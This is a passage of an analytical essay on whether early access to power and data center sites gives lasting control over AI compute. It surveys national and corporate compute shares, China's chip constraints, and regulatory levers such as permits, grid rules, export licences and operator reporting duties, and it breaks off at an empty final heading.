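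Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government could claim legal authority over 76% of the world's compute. They start with Synergy's 54% for sites on American soil and add the American-operated share of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

If American companies operate 56% of AI data centers abroad, rather than 48%, then those sites and the ones in the United States together make up 80% of the total. But this calculation relies on Synergy's figure, which doesn't measure AI compute. The customs estimates put 72% of AI compute in the United States, 10% in China and 18% in other countries. If American companies operate 56% of that 18% and nothing in China, the combined share is 82%. That is close to the first result, but foreign sites now contribute 10 percentage points instead of 26. On these numbers, the US government's legal reach over AI compute comes overwhelmingly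 from sites at home.

A government's legal reach is also weaker than control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where companies have their headquarters with where production happens, across the whole AI supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine kinds of position in the chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one kind, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a headquarters nor a factory proves that a government has control.

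Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project outside the United States whose GPUs they could identify depended on American designs for at least some of those GPUs.

### Countries that can train models, only run them, or do neither

Compute on a country's territory gives its government less influence over how companies develop AI if the chips are too weak for training. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, checked which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each of 187 "cloud regions", which are groups of data centers run by one provider in one area. They covered three American and three Chinese providers and sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

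- The "Compute North" has chips suited to training, meaning the A100 of 2020 or the H100. It consists of the United States, China and 15 others, nearly all of them rich.
- The "Compute South" has only an older chip from 2017, which is better suited to running finished models. It has 13 members, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.
- The "Compute Desert" is the rest of the world, where none of the six providers rented out AI chips.

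China had more regions with GPUs than the United States, 27 to 22, but eight American regions offered the H100 and no Chinese region did. The mapping counts regions, so one with a hundred GPUs carries the same weight as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out Google's own chips and clusters that companies or governments keep for their own use. Finland, for example, is in the Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a public supercomputer with almost 12,000 GPUs.

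Cheap power does not explain these groups well. Norway, Qatar and the UAE all had cloud regions in 2023, but none of those regions had GPUs. The Netherlands was the only country besides the United States with a cloud region that had H100s, and a new data center there can now wait up to ten years for a grid connection.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts about the pattern. Export controls explain why China has older chips, but not why Brazil does. For other countries, some experts pointed to demand. The first large group of companies training AI models was American, so cloud providers put their best chips in the United States. Developers elsewhere could send their training work there with little loss of performance, which gave providers less reason to build large clusters abroad. An early lead could plausibly last this way, but it would depend on customers and economies of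 scale, not on rights to power.

The 2023 mapping placed the UAE in the Desert category, but within about three years the country was building a 1 GW site for OpenAI, after the US government agreed to allow the chip exports.

### China has the power but not the chips

China has only 10% of AI compute because it lacks advanced chips. It already has more than enough electricity for every AI chip it can make, as Patel said in March 2026, so its share should be much larger if power holdings decided who has compute.

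Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion and has 170 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 480 H100s per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene. Horinger cost a little less per megawatt than a typical American site, so its main disadvantage is how little compute Huawei gets for the money and power. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 351 MW by early 2028, but the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s. The site would then have over 40% of the power of Abilene's computing equipment today and 14% of its compute.

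Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get in China in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. By then, each chip's performance would also limit Huawei's output. Chinese chips also have worse software, so Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

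Government decisions could change China's share much faster than new power plants could. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a scenario in which the United States exports three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in one year. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents of compute. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the exports would more than double that amount.

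Beijing also limits imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Those chips would add nearly a third to China's total. Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad, which the location and ownership figures for China don't include.

Power might become more important if China solves its chip problem. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because by then China might be able to make the machines that print the most advanced chips, while American companies might be running short of power. This is speculative, but it supports the importance of power better than the current figures do. It also suggests that today's distribution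 of compute is not locked in, since China is now far behind and could take the lead.

### Whether planned sites will change the shares

New chips quickly come to supply most of the world's AI compute. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total AI compute triples over the next year, as it did in 2025, two-thirds of it will be new.

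A simple calculation gives an idea of how fast a national share could move. Suppose the United States has 72% of the stock and the stock triples every year:

- If it gets 78% of new compute, its share rises to 76% after one year and 77% after two.
- If it gets only 60%, its share falls to 64% after one year and 61% after two.

No one has published a complete list of planned sites. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) charted planned AI clusters through 2030 but left out China because they had too little information. The projects below are a selection, and their sizes aren't strictly comparable.

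| Project | Country | Owner or developer | Planned size | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | SpaceXAI | 1.4 million H100-equivalents | Partly open |
| Abilene expansion for Microsoft | United States | Crusoe | Two buildings with a 0.9 GW power plant | Agreed in 2026 |
| Abu Dhabi campus | UAE | G42 | 5 GW | Buildings finished for 0.2 GW |
| Humain's sites | Saudi Arabia | Humain | More than 6 GW | Seeking an initial $2.5 billion |
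| Campus near Paris | France | MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia | More than $30 billion | Planned |
| Horinger | China | Huawei | 0.35 GW of computing equipment | 0.17 GW open |

The Gulf plans total about 11 GW, most of it with no firm date. OpenAI alone expects to use a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI, and some of that will presumably be in Abu Dhabi. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the gigawatt-scale projects in France and Australia to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier. The US share will therefore probably stay near three-quarters for the next year or two, unless export rules change a lot. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) covers both looser and much stricter US controls and describes a middle path as more likely.

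The Gulf projects could raise the share of compute located in the UAE much more than the share the UAE uses, since the Abu Dhabi campus is mainly for American companies. An observer could easily mistake the rise in compute located there for growing UAE control.

Shares of compute by user may change fastest. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and grew a third faster than the world total each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. Epoch AI presents this as an illustration, not a forecast. But two companies that own almost no data centers could come to use most of the world's AI compute while the hyperscalers still own their 71%.

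### What a match between power and compute can show

The companies that sign the most power contracts are also among those with the most chips. This is weak evidence that the contracts gave them the compute, because rich companies can afford both. A company could also win customers and order chips first, and only then look for electricity.

Oracle is a more informative case because it grew so quickly. Its capital spending rose from about $7 billion in 2023 to $35 billion in the year to November 2025. SemiAnalysis found that Oracle leased more data center capacity in the United States than any other company between November 2023 and January 2025, over 2 GW. Early access to powered buildings very likely helped it become one of the five largest owners of AI compute. But Oracle rented those buildings, and the landlords who held the sites first did not become the main owners of the chips. Most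 of Oracle's spending went on computing equipment, and it also had OpenAI as a customer.

China has plentiful power but not a large share of compute, so power alone isn't enough to produce one. Power may still matter where chips are available, as they are to American companies. But chip supply limits those companies too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concludes that chip production has become a binding constraint on the pace of building in 2026. While that lasts, extra power would mostly change which companies install chips and where, not the total number of chips.

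The national figures also don't show whether location, ownership, operation or use gives control, because the United States leads in all four. Better evidence would come from comparing similar companies with equal access to chips, some of which got grid connections on time and others of which were delayed for reasons outside their control. If the delayed companies still had less compute after two rounds of chip replacement, early access to power would look like a lasting advantage. That comparison isn't yet possible because most of the chips in today's estimates are less than three years old.

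## What can end an early advantage

Step 3 of the argument requires the leading holders of compute to keep their positions through several generations of hardware. A holder that stops building while everyone else continues can lose its position even if it keeps its site.

### Growth

Suppose the world has 10 GW of AI data centers and one company holds 3 GW, or 30%. If the total grows to 100 GW and the company adds nothing, its share falls to 3%. To stay at 30%, it would have to build another 27 GW. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost at $38 billion per gigawatt, so the expansion would cost about $1 trillion.

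How long the power used for the world's AI compute takes to grow from 10 to 100 GW depends on the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold a year, so its compute per watt rose by roughly a third each year. If the world's compute kept tripling annually with the same efficiency gains, its power use would grow about 2.25-fold a year (3 ÷ 1.33) and reach 100 GW in just under three years. If power use grew 25% a year instead, it would take about ten years.

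If the company also kept its old chips, its share of compute would fall below 3%. Newer chips have a further advantage in running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The record size for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and one owner rarely holds the record for long.

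| Record from | Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |

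The estimates in this paragraph come from Epoch AI. Colossus 1 was the largest site for less than ten months, longer than any site since. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, which also belongs to SpaceXAI. Amazon regained the lead twice by expanding its New Carlisle site, which suggests that room to expand matters more than the first buildings.

Early holders can keep their advantage by continuing to expand. The five hyperscalers increased their share of the world's AI compute during 2024 and 2025 even as the total multiplied, but they had to keep buying new chips and opening new sites to do it. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, then nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Because it rented most of that compute, its rise is stronger evidence against lock-in among AI developers than among the companies that supply their compute.

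Growth also has to slow eventually. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW. Ten times that much power, used continuously for a year, would equal about 60% of the electricity the United States generated in 2023. Epoch AI also finds that the growth rate of new capacity has already fallen, from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024, and PJM's utilities have lowered their forecasts of demand from large loads. Dilution is therefore a strong objection to step 3 for the next few years but a weaker one for the 2030s, because a company can keep its share without building much once the total stops growing quickly.

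### Cheaper AI

A latecomer might not need to match an early holder's compute if AI of the same ability keeps getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

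The cost of a new ability falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up, so some of the early fall probably comes from shrinking profit margins rather than a drop in the compute required. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold on another.

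The owner of a gigawatt data center site can't keep a particular AI capability to itself for long. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a single consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures of performance.

As AI methods have become cheaper, frontier developers have used the savings to do more. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A company with ten times its rival's compute can adopt the same cheaper methods and still train larger models or serve more users. Falling costs therefore weaken control over what today's best models can do, but not over the largest concentrations of compute. They would threaten those concentrations only if extra compute stopped producing AI that people would pay more for.

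### Training one model at several sites

A company that can't get several gigawatts of power in one place could link smaller sites. Each site keeps a copy of the model and uses its part of a batch of training data to calculate how the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change. The sites then combine their results and update every copy. In ordinary training they do this after each batch, so the links between them have to be very fast.

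Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a 10 GW example in which 4,800 km of fiber connects 23 sites near existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Processing a batch takes about five seconds and combining the results takes less than a quarter of a second, so a 100-day training run would last at most five days longer than at a single site.

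The links would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of one large transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers. Installing the fiber would account for $290 million and switches for $120 million. Epoch AI didn't show that the 23 plants could spare the power, and it thinks it unlikely that all of them could.

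Real demonstrations have been much smaller than the 10 GW example, whose model has 72 trillion parameters. In May 2025 Nvidia tested a similar approach on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Other methods need far less communication. With Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, each site trains alone for many steps before sharing its changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, describes a version in which sites also don't have to wait for each other. A central program merges updates from whichever groups of chips are ready. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, dividing the chips into 16 groups instead of one raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. The models were about as good as those from ordinary training, but the team's physical experiments used only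 thousands of chips.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment that used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model was as good as one trained in a single data center. The links were over a million times slower than those in Epoch AI's 10 GW example, but the model was also 6,000 times smaller.

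Training may also be able to use network links more efficiently. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 km of fiber and found that sending each number in an update with 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the rate of updates. The fully trained model in that test had only 22,000 parameters, so the right number of bits for a frontier model is still unknown.

Volunteers and small companies that pool computers over the public internet are much further from the frontier. Their largest training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The compute used in these runs has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. At those rates, catching up would take about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the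 volunteers can gather enough chips this decade.

A large company could plausibly get around a shortage of gigawatt connections by linking sites. Most would still prefer one campus, which needs fewer permits, has fewer points of failure and can use training methods that require more communication. Early holders can link their sites too, as Microsoft plans to do. A latecomer would still need the same number of chips and the same total power, but it could get the power in smaller amounts that utilities can supply more easily. That makes it hard to keep rivals out by holding the few places that can supply several gigawatts.

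### Cancelled and resold capacity

Early holders sometimes give up capacity by choice. In March 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned about 2 GW of data center projects in the United States and Europe over the previous six months, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity.

A year later, Microsoft was the one that gained capacity, taking the two buildings at Abilene that OpenAI didn't want. Epoch AI expects those buildings to hold the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s by November 2027, about 50% more than OpenAI's first eight, even though OpenAI had been there since the site's AI business began.

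A company can also keep a site and sell access to it, as xAI did when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. A site can stay in use even after its owner becomes insolvent. Core Scientific, the bitcoin miner, went through bankruptcy and then leased its powered buildings to CoreWeave. Cancelling a power contract costs a hyperscaler little compared with the value of a site. Unlike the damage from Iran's drones, a cancelled lease leaves the buildings and grid connection ready for someone else.

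No leading AI developer has gone bankrupt yet, but utilities worry that one could. Epoch AI suggests that this worry is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic relied on larger companies to build their data centers. Utilities may also prefer several smaller customers in different regions, since it is easier to find a new customer for a 300 MW site than for a 3 GW one.

These cases suggest that getting a site first does not guarantee keeping control of it. They are weaker evidence on whether outsiders can get in, because the companies that took over the capacity were mostly very large or, like Anthropic, had very large companies as suppliers. If a crash in AI spending forced many owners to sell at once, smaller companies might buy sites cheaply, but the richest companies would still be the most likely buyers.

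### Local opposition and moratoria

Opposition to data centers can help the owners of existing sites. Brookings reported in August 2026 that bills for a statewide moratorium on new data centers were advancing with bipartisan support in some US states, and that some counties already had moratoria in force. Residents object to the effects on power prices, water and land, and to how few jobs the sites bring. A ban on new construction usually doesn't affect operating sites, so their owners face fewer new competitors nearby.

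Singapore's government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and began accepting limited applications again in 2022. The shortage benefited owners of existing sites but didn't protect them from competition, because developers moved across the border to Johor, Malaysia, an hour's drive away. Epoch AI estimates that compute at one Johor site, DayOne's Nusajaya campus, grew from the equivalent of 34,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026.

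A moratorium can also stop existing owners from expanding, which reduces their share of compute when the total is growing fast. A national ban would do the same to a whole country's share. If US compute stayed fixed while compute in the rest of the world doubled each year, the US share would fall from 72% to 39% in two years, unless the United States also restricted chip exports. A moratorium therefore gives early holders a lasting advantage only if growth is slow enough that they don't need to expand, or if the moratorium covers most of the places where rivals could build. County bans cover far fewer places than that, though a series of statewide bans might begin to cover enough.

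### The aluminium smelters of the Pacific Northwest

Aluminium smelters in the US Pacific Northwest offer a much longer record of an industry built around power contracts. Smelting needs a large, steady supply of electricity, which the federal dams on the Columbia River could provide. In December 1939 the aluminium company Alcoa signed a contract with the agency now called the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA). The region eventually had ten smelters with 40% of US capacity, according to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body. At their peak they used an average of 3,150 MW, more than two and a half times what Abilene's first eight buildings need.

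The smelters had a stronger legal position than any AI company has today. A 1980 law gave them the long-term contracts they wanted. It also barred BPA from selling power directly to new industrial customers (BPA, 2024).

Long contracts did not keep the power cheap. Between 1979 and 1983 BPA raised its rates by nearly 250%, while it and its customers were paying for a troubled nuclear program. In 1996 and 1997, when electricity cost less on the open market, the smelters gave up part of their contracts to buy it there. BPA cut their supply to about 60% of the earlier amount and planned a further cut to 40% in 2001.

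During the West Coast power crisis of 2000 and 2001, wholesale prices rose to 10 or 20 times their normal level, and sometimes higher. Smelters that still had cheap power could earn more by selling it than by making aluminium. In December 2000, Norsk Hydro cut production at one smelter by 75% and sold the power back to BPA, according to *Northwest aluminum smelters curtail production to sell electricity instead of aluminum* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2000). In June 2001, BPA agreed to pay a smelter owner $20 per megawatt-hour to stay shut, with part of the money going to workers' wages (GlobeSt, 2001). By that summer, all ten smelters were closed or barely running.

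Some restarted, but most closed for good. BPA had 35 direct industrial customers in 1995 and now has one, a paper company. Most of the power that the others used now goes to public utilities.

The smelters' early advantage lasted about 60 years, which is better evidence for step 3 than anything in the short history of AI data centers. It lasted that long partly because smelting changed slowly. It ended when smelters abroad had cheaper power and labor, and when other customers in the region would pay more for the electricity.

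A rise in electricity prices alone would be less dangerous to an AI data center than it was to the aluminium smelters. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours, and the metal sold for roughly $1,500 a tonne in 2000. A smelter therefore earned about $100 per megawatt-hour before paying for raw materials, while the US site in the Carnegie model starts out earning about $2,700 per megawatt-hour. Even if the site's electricity price rose 20-fold, from $75 to $1,500 per megawatt-hour, it would make more by running its chips than by selling the power. A collapse in the price of compute would be a bigger threat, much as cheap foreign aluminium was to the smelters.

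A power contract also did little for Alcoa once it had no profitable use for the electricity. After idling its smelter at Wenatchee, Washington, the company kept its contract with the local utility in case it wanted to restart. It faced a $67 million charge if it didn't restart by June 2017, and it agreed to pay $7.3 million for more time.

A smelter's grid connection can stay valuable for decades and then pass to another industry after the smelter closes. One Kentucky smelter closed in 2022, after more than 50 years, because electricity cost too much. TeraWulf has bought the property, which still has its 482 MW connection, to build a data center, according to AlCircle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role*. Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) reports that Alcoa has been trying to sell ten former US smelter sites to buyers who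 want their power equipment.

### How long an advantage may last

At current growth rates, a single site keeps its lead for only months, and a company that stops building loses most of its share in about three years. An early grid connection probably helps for longer, perhaps four to eight years (a rough judgment), or one to two generations of chips. That is roughly how long a determined rival might need to get comparable power in a slow market, whether by waiting for the grid, linking smaller sites or building its own plant. It could take much less time in Texas and somewhat more in the Netherlands.

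The advantage could last for decades if growth slowed sharply while new connections stayed hard to get. Early holders would no longer have to build just to keep their share, and rivals would have few ways to catch up. But the most important sites would be those companies held when growth slowed, perhaps in the early 2030s. A company that signed contracts in 2026 would benefit only if it had kept expanding until then.

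A short lead in compute could also have lasting effects because of the AI it produces. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect better models to bring a developer more customers and revenue, as well as better internal tools for making the next generation. As AI does more of the research, a one-year lead could become very hard to close. This is the strongest argument for a lasting advantage, but it depends on how a company uses its compute during that year. A developer using rented chips could gain just as much, even though the company renting them out would hold the power contract.

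## What fixed sites let a government regulate

A data center usually stays in place for decades, within reach of local officials, even if it is the world's largest for only a few months. Step 5 of the argument is that the location of these sites determines what governments can regulate. That would be true only if officials' powers over a building strongly affected the AI that runs inside it, and if governments had no easier way to regulate the companies.

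### Why compute is easier to govern than models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify four properties that make compute a practical target for regulation:

- Detectability: large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a big building that uses a lot of power.
- Excludability: a chip is a physical object, so whoever holds it can stop others from using it.
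- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Supply chain concentration: a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" rates compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration. A trained model rates low on detectability and quantifiability, and anyone who has its weights can copy them.

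A fixed site helps regulators most by making AI compute easier to detect. A US data center takes about two years to go from approval to first operation, so a regulator that reads permit applications can learn about it well before it opens. A fixed site also makes it easier to exclude users, because officials can find the people who can switch off the chips.

Fixed sites are less useful for measuring compute. Abilene gets about 2.6 times as much compute from each megawatt as Huawei's site at Horinger, so an official who knew only a site's power could badly misjudge its compute. The concentration of the supply chain does not depend on where the chips end up.

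Sastry and colleagues also point out that a single copy of a model needs relatively little compute to run. A government that fully controlled every large site could therefore stop a large training run but might miss a stolen model running on a few machines elsewhere.

### Who holds each lever

Officials in the United States have several ways to influence a data center, and most of them were designed for other purposes.

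| Lever | Who holds it | Use so far | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | Cities, counties and states | Refusals and temporary bans | Before construction or expansion |
| Conditions on a grid connection | State regulators, utilities and grid operators | Fees, deposits and disclosure | Mostly before connection |
| Electricity tariff | State regulators | Minimum payments | While the site buys power |
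| Federal land lease | The agency that owns the land | Inspection and environmental terms | Agreed before construction, then for up to 50 years |
| Export licence | Commerce Department | Limits on which foreign sites get chips | At each delivery of chips |
| Duties on operators | Congress or the president | Reporting rules in a 2023 order, since revoked | Throughout operation |
| Disconnection | Grid operators and utilities | Power emergencies | Throughout operation |

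### Permission to build and connect

Local governments already use their planning powers to stop data centers. *The Rack Report* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Perkins Coie, lists temporary bans ranging from 45 days in Monterey Park, California, to a year in Chatham County, North Carolina. City councils in Arizona rejected some large AI data centers. These disputes were about water, power, noise and land, not about what the AI would do. Local officials aren't always sure they have the power to act. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners twice declined to pause applications after lawyers and others questioned their authority.

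One bill in Congress would halt data center construction to force a decision on AI safety. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March 2026 as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The pause would also last until there were national safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). The House version would ban new data centers and the expansion of existing ones until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

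Such a ban would limit the electricity available for AI more than it would limit compute. OpenAI's compute per watt has risen by about a third each year. At that rate, an owner that replaced its chips after four years would get about three times as much compute from the same connection (1.33⁴ ≈ 3.1), unless the law counted new chips as an expansion.

Texas has used grid connections to get information about data centers. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking to connect to the grid run by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. No project could go ahead until the audit was complete, and any that failed to comply would be denied a connection. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists what each project had to disclose, including its power and water use, public subsidies, and who owns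 and controls it.

By threatening to withhold power, a government may get answers from data centers that didn't respond to a survey. The Office of the Texas Governor said in its letter ordering the audit that some data centers had failed to comply with an earlier state survey of their water and power use. The audit's question about ownership would also be useful to an AI regulator, but the published questions don't cover who will use the compute or what they will train.

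The Texas governor's data center audit delayed ERCOT's review of an estimated 474 GW of connection requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December and might collect information from more than 400 large and medium-sized electricity users (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*). The industry supported the audit, but policy watchers doubted it would slow growth much (Cobler, 2026, *Texas’ data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support*).

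Most of these powers weaken once a site has its permits and grid connection, but they return when the owner wants to expand. Texas's standards for connecting large loads, for example, cover both new and expanded connections. While the industry is growing fast, an owner has to keep expanding to maintain its share of compute, so regulators should get several more chances to set conditions, though far fewer if growth slows.

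### Leases and licences that outlast construction

A government that owns the land under a data center can write its conditions into the lease. Perkins Coie describes US Army leases that give the Army a right to inspect the site and can last up to 50 years, which would cover about 12 generations of chips. In principle, an agency could also ask a tenant to report large training runs or admit AI safety inspectors, without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. But the agency has to get the tenant to agree before construction, and a developer that disliked the terms could build on private land.

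The US government can use export licences to set new terms each time a foreign site needs to replace its chips. The site's owner can't move its substation to a country with easier access to chips, which strengthens the government's influence. However, licences give the government no direct control over chips already installed, and they don't apply to sites in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is located.

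### Duties on operators

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes requiring cloud operators to check on large customers and cut off those who break the rules, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

Data center operators can check some of a customer's activity using data they already collect for billing and maintenance. That data is probably enough to distinguish training from running a finished model and to estimate how much compute the customer used. Operators can't currently tell what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

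*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports one set of tests in which software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. No one has systematically tested how well it works when customers disguise what they are doing. A customer can also split its work between several operators so that none of them sees the whole.

The United States briefly had a version of these duties. An executive order of October 2023 required reports on clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast internal networks. That threshold is roughly 50,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed, about a twentieth of what Abilene has now. The order also called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that reporting by cloud companies is workable, although nobody learned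 how accurate the reports would be if companies had reason to lie.

Data center operators are poorly placed to monitor AI developers when they are the developers themselves. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI supply compute to their own AI teams, which used 52% of the compute that the five largest developers used at the end of 2025. *Governing Through the Cloud* would apply the same duties to these companies, so that they couldn't avoid the duties by calling their use internal. But each company would be keeping records on itself, so a regulator would need its own auditors to check those records.

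These duties would fall on the company that operates the data centers, wherever the data centers are. The US government could impose them on American operators abroad, which would cover chips that export licences no longer affect. Richardson and colleagues compared investment in American-operated and Chinese-operated projects. All of this investment was in American-operated projects in 26 countries and in Chinese-operated projects in eight. A host country could impose its own duties on the same operators, but it would have to make a foreign company comply.

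### Texas's law on cutting off large loads

Disconnection is the bluntest lever, and Texas has written it into law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, sets rules for sites that need more than 75 MW. Its stated aims are to support business development, avoid spending on infrastructure that nobody ends up using, and keep the grid reliable. It lets the grid operator reduce a data center's demand in several ways:

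- When there is too little power and utilities have to impose blackouts, they can cut off large customers. The necessary equipment must be in place before a customer connects. This rule covers sites connected after December 31, 2025, with exceptions for some critical industrial and natural gas facilities.
- Before it gets to that point, ERCOT can have a site with large backup generators either run them or reduce its demand. It must first have used almost all the reserves it can buy on the market.
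- ERCOT can also pay large customers that volunteer to cut their demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

Texas regulators may impose further conditions on a data center beside an existing power plant, and must review any open-ended conditions at least every five years. In July 2026 they approved an AI data center next to a wind farm on the condition that it cut its power demand rapidly in grid emergencies (Wilden 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

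The law gives Texas no authority to cut off a data center because of the AI it runs. Even in an emergency, the rule on backup generators lets a site keep computing on its own power. A short blackout also does little lasting harm to a training run, since developers regularly save copies they can resume from.

Still, because new sites have to install the equipment first, the legislature could later let a court shut down a dangerous training run without having to refit every one of them. The connection rules also apply to whoever takes over a customer's business, so an owner can't escape them by selling the site. Older sites would be harder to cover, and a data center with its own gas plant and no grid connection would be out of ERCOT's reach. The state would need other powers to regulate such a site, such as its control over air pollution permits.

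Shutting down a whole site would also punish companies that had done nothing wrong. Closing Abilene, for example, would hurt Crusoe and Oracle as well as OpenAI. In the Carnegie model, a 100 MW site initially earns about $6.6 million a day, so closing a 1 GW site would cost about $66 million a day. An operator can suspend one customer without affecting the rest, which makes it a much better enforcer for most purposes.

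### Laws that apply to companies wherever their chips are

The European Union hosts less than 5% of the world's AI compute but has some of the strongest legal powers over AI developers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

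For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, as much as a 1 GW site would lose in about 23 days without power. The European Commission can impose it even if the company has no data center in Europe. The EU has this power because developers don't want to lose access to its large market.

The main proposals in the US Congress also focus on companies. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. A regulator with those powers would have little need to control AI through county planning decisions about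 data center sites.

These laws are a serious problem for step 5, because they let governments regulate AI without controlling the sites. But information from the sites could make the laws work better. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical way to check the figures. An operator's records could reveal a training run that a developer had left out of its report. Physical control of a site would also matter if a company ignored an order to stop, although most companies with customers and assets in a country would probably obey its courts before anyone cut the power.

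### Objections to regulating AI through sites

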